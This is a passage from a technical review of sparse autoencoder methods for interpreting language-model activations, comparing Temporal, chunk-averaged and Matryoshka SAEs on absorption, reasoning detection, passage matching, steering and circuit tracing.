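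The method seems to sort latents more than it removes the local ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level group scored 0.10 and the low-level group 0.15 on a measure of how sharply latents change from token to token, where lower scores mean smoother latents. The whole dictionary scored 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The separation is also incomplete, since both groups predicted part of speech about equally well. This makes sense because the high-level latents still have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and word identity is a large part of it.

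Temporal SAEs reconstruct activations almost as well as BatchTopK SAEs, explaining 75% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B compared with 76%. Their main drawback is that they need more memory, because every training example also requires the previous token's activation. With the same memory, the batches have to be smaller. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related design in which each latent has a state that accumulates its activity over successive tokens.

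### Encoding averages over spans

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, stop encoding individual tokens altogether. They divide documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, average the model's activations over each chunk, and train SAEs on the averages. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ is the SAE's output for the first, two of their losses are

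$$L_{mean} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2$$

$$L_{cross} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\big)$$

averaged over chunks, plus the usual term to revive inactive latents. The first trains an SAE they call Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs its own input. The second trains Cross-Chunk, which predicts the neighbouring chunk. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both.

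Averaging over a chunk weakens anything that appears only once. If a word with strength 5 appears once in a chunk of 128 tokens, it contributes about 0.04 to the average, while a topic with strength 1 on every token contributes 1. A word such as "the" appears several times in most chunks, but its share varies little from chunk to chunk, so the decoder bias can supply most of it. Cross-Chunk weakens one-off details further, because details that appear in only one of the two chunks don't help predict the other.

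The experiments used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 latents, K = 128 and the same billion tokens for every method. To estimate how many latents represent meaning, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 from each dictionary and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A latent counted as high-level if a single concept explained at least six of the texts and no rule about wording or formatting could explain the pattern. Of the sampled latents, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK.

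The BatchTopK figure shows that latents for surface patterns also appear in SAEs that aren't extremely sparse, since K = 128 is larger than in many public ones. But the other 82.8% include latents for phrases, punctuation and formatting, and some with no clear pattern, as well as word latents. K = 128 is still below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for Gemma-2-2B, though the best value for this model may differ.

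Temporal SAEs scored 16.8% on the same test, slightly below BatchTopK. This does not necessarily contradict Bhalla and colleagues' results, because the sample covers the whole dictionary, and 80% of a Temporal SAE's latents belong to the low-level group by design. Scoring the high-level group separately would be a better test of the method.

Chunk-level SAEs also get far fewer training examples from the same text. Wang and colleagues got about 2.5 million pairs of chunks, or 5 million averages, from a billion tokens, while the token-level SAEs trained on the individual activations from those tokens.

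Anyone using this method should check for oversized activations at the first position before averaging, because Wang and colleagues exclude only padding from their averages. If the first activation is 100 times as long as the others, it adds about 3 times an ordinary activation's length to the average of a 32-token chunk, but only about 0.2 times that length to the average of a 512-token chunk. The SAE could then use capacity to represent chunk length.

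### Backtracking without "wait"

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that many latents that seem to represent reasoning respond to words that are common in it. Wang and colleagues tested for the same weakness by removing such words and keeping the reasoning. One of their five types of reasoning was backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. For each type, they proceeded as follows:

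1. A language model wrote 500 passages containing that type of reasoning, and the researchers set 100 aside for testing.
2. They used the others to choose one latent from each SAE, and set its detection threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed it.
3. The language model rewrote each test passage in new words, keeping the reasoning but removing cues such as "wait".
4. It also wrote a version that kept some of the original words but not the reasoning.

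Mean-Chunk's latent detected backtracking in 66% of the passages without cue words. The BatchTopK and Temporal SAE latents detected it in fewer than 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate the thresholds allow. On the original passages, Temporal SAEs had the highest detection rate across the five types, so the token-level latents seem to have relied heavily on wording.

The test is harder for the token-level SAEs than for the chunk-level ones, because the rewriting removed the words on which the BatchTopK and Temporal latents had fired, as well as common cue words. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, since someone searching for reasoning would want to find passages without those words. The experiment shows that the chosen token-level latents fail without their trigger words, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail on natural text. Another latent in the same dictionary might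 also do better.

The results also depend on the scoring method. A token-level latent counted as detecting a passage if its activation exceeded the threshold at any token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged BatchTopK's codes over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, its detection rate for backtracking in the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, while its rate of correctly rejecting passages that had the words but not the reasoning rose by 24 points. Averaging an existing SAE's codes therefore reduces false alarms with little extra computation, but the latent misses more real cases.

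Cross-Chunk did best at finding related passages. The task was to match a chunk with another from the same document that shared few words with it, among 749 candidates of equal length. Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal SAEs. Its training loss closely resembles this task, so the result is better evidence of its value for search than of the general quality of its latents.

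### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address absorption directly. Their SAE has several nested dictionaries, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller ones, and every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \text{a term to revive inactive latents}$$

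Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the values of $m$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the largest. If the general latent stopped firing on "short", only the largest dictionary could make up for it, so absorption would raise the errors of the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues observed a difference between ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, a latent for female words didn't fire on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

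At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train, but they did better at sparse probing at every L0 tested, from 20 to 320. The size of the benefit depends on the setup. Bhalla and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs with K = 20 and only two levels, and 0.24 for their Temporal SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another L0.

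Matryoshka SAEs protect general latents, but that doesn't necessarily make room for context. The smallest dictionary has to reduce the error with few latents, and latents for very common words are among the best at that. Bhalla and colleagues found that Matryoshka codes clustered clearly by part of speech but only slightly by subject. They also searched a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and listed 58 latents that activate specifically on "the". The count is approximate because the search relied on automatically written descriptions, but it shows that nesting doesn't prevent a dictionary from using many latents for one word.

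### The L0 of the inner dictionaries

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE have a lower L0 than the SAE as a whole. Bussmann and colleagues' code applies BatchTopK once, to all 65,536 latents, and each level then uses the active latents that belong to it. If 40 latents are active on a token and 15 of them are among the first 2,048, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct that token with only those 15.

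That isn't necessarily too few, since a small dictionary represents fewer features. But the number of active latents it needs doesn't shrink in proportion to its size, because it tends to represent the most common features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, halving the number of latents lowered the best L0 only from 11 to about 7.6. A dictionary with 3% of the latents could therefore need much more than 3% of the slots. Training favors the inner levels to some extent, because a latent in the smallest dictionary can reduce all five errors, while one that belongs only to the largest can reduce just one, but no rule reserves slots for the inner levels. Counting the active latents at each level on held-out text, and comparing the result with the best L0 for an ordinary SAE of the same size, can show whether a level has too few.

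A better-documented problem comes from the small size of the inner levels. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that nesting reduces absorption but increases mixing, because the inner levels are narrow SAEs. In their tests, width affected mixing much more than L0 did, so raising K might not help the inner levels much.

One remedy is to weight each level's error separately. Absorption and mixing push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the two effects nearly cancel.

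They then trained SAEs with five levels on Gemma-2-2B, with K = 40 and ten seeds per setting. In one setting, each level's weight was 0.75 times that of the next larger level, which gave the smallest level a weight of about 0.32. This worked better than equal weights on sparse probing and two other tests, while absorption stayed low. Larger weights on the inner levels did better on one test of removing unwanted associations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also note that a single weight per level can't balance the two effects for every feature.

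### Choosing a method for a purpose

The methods differ in what they let a user do with a single token, which often matters more than their average scores.

| Method | Separate code for each token | Can stand in for a token's activation | Where a word's usual contribution goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized | Yes | Yes, if the token is known | Largely to the lookup table |
| Temporal | Yes | Yes | To both groups of latents |
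| Chunk-level | No | No | Mostly lost in the average |
| Matryoshka | Yes | Yes | To latents at any level |

To locate a property at one token, such as which word in a sentence is a person's name, you need a code for every token. A Matryoshka SAE is a reasonable choice because its general latents miss fewer of the cases they should cover. The high-level latents of a Temporal SAE are less suitable because the loss encourages them to stay active on neighbouring tokens. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and found that some of these latents kept firing after the text changed. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context, but the training loss could also cause this.

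Chunk-level SAEs have the best results so far for finding topics in a large collection, and Cross-Chunk is the natural choice for matching passages. Temporal SAEs are more useful for following how a topic changes within a text. Bhalla and colleagues used a Temporal SAE to study pairs of chatbot responses in which human raters had chosen the less harmful response. Latents for crime and violence were more active on the rejected responses, as expected, but so were latents for legal language and transition words. This led them to find that the rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for the chosen ones. A safety model trained on this data could learn to prefer short answers.

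Latents for context also seem to work better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output. In Bhalla and colleagues' test of 30 concepts, Temporal SAEs balanced expressing the concept and staying coherent better than two Matryoshka SAEs did. Strong steering with a Matryoshka latent often made the model repeat the same tokens. Mean-Chunk scored highest in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which included Temporal SAEs. The scores use each latent's best result across several steering strengths, so a user who can't try several should expect weaker results.

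Tracing computation means following how latents in one layer affect later layers and the model's output. This requires an SAE whose output can replace the activation at each token, which rules out chunk-level SAEs. A Tokenized SAE is convenient because each entry in its lookup table is already labeled by its token, but any experiment that changes an activation has to account for the table separately. Prediction loss is a better guide than explained variance when choosing an SAE for tracing.

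Users sometimes want token-level latents. Bhalla and colleagues mention poetry and code, where vowel sounds and closing brackets matter. These latents are also useful for studying how a model spells a word, copies a name from earlier in the text, or reacts to a trigger word. Earlier ablations suggest that many such latents carry information the model contains, so a method that hides them could hide part of the explanation. For these tasks, an ordinary SAE with a well-chosen L0 is a better starting point than a Tokenized or chunk-level one.
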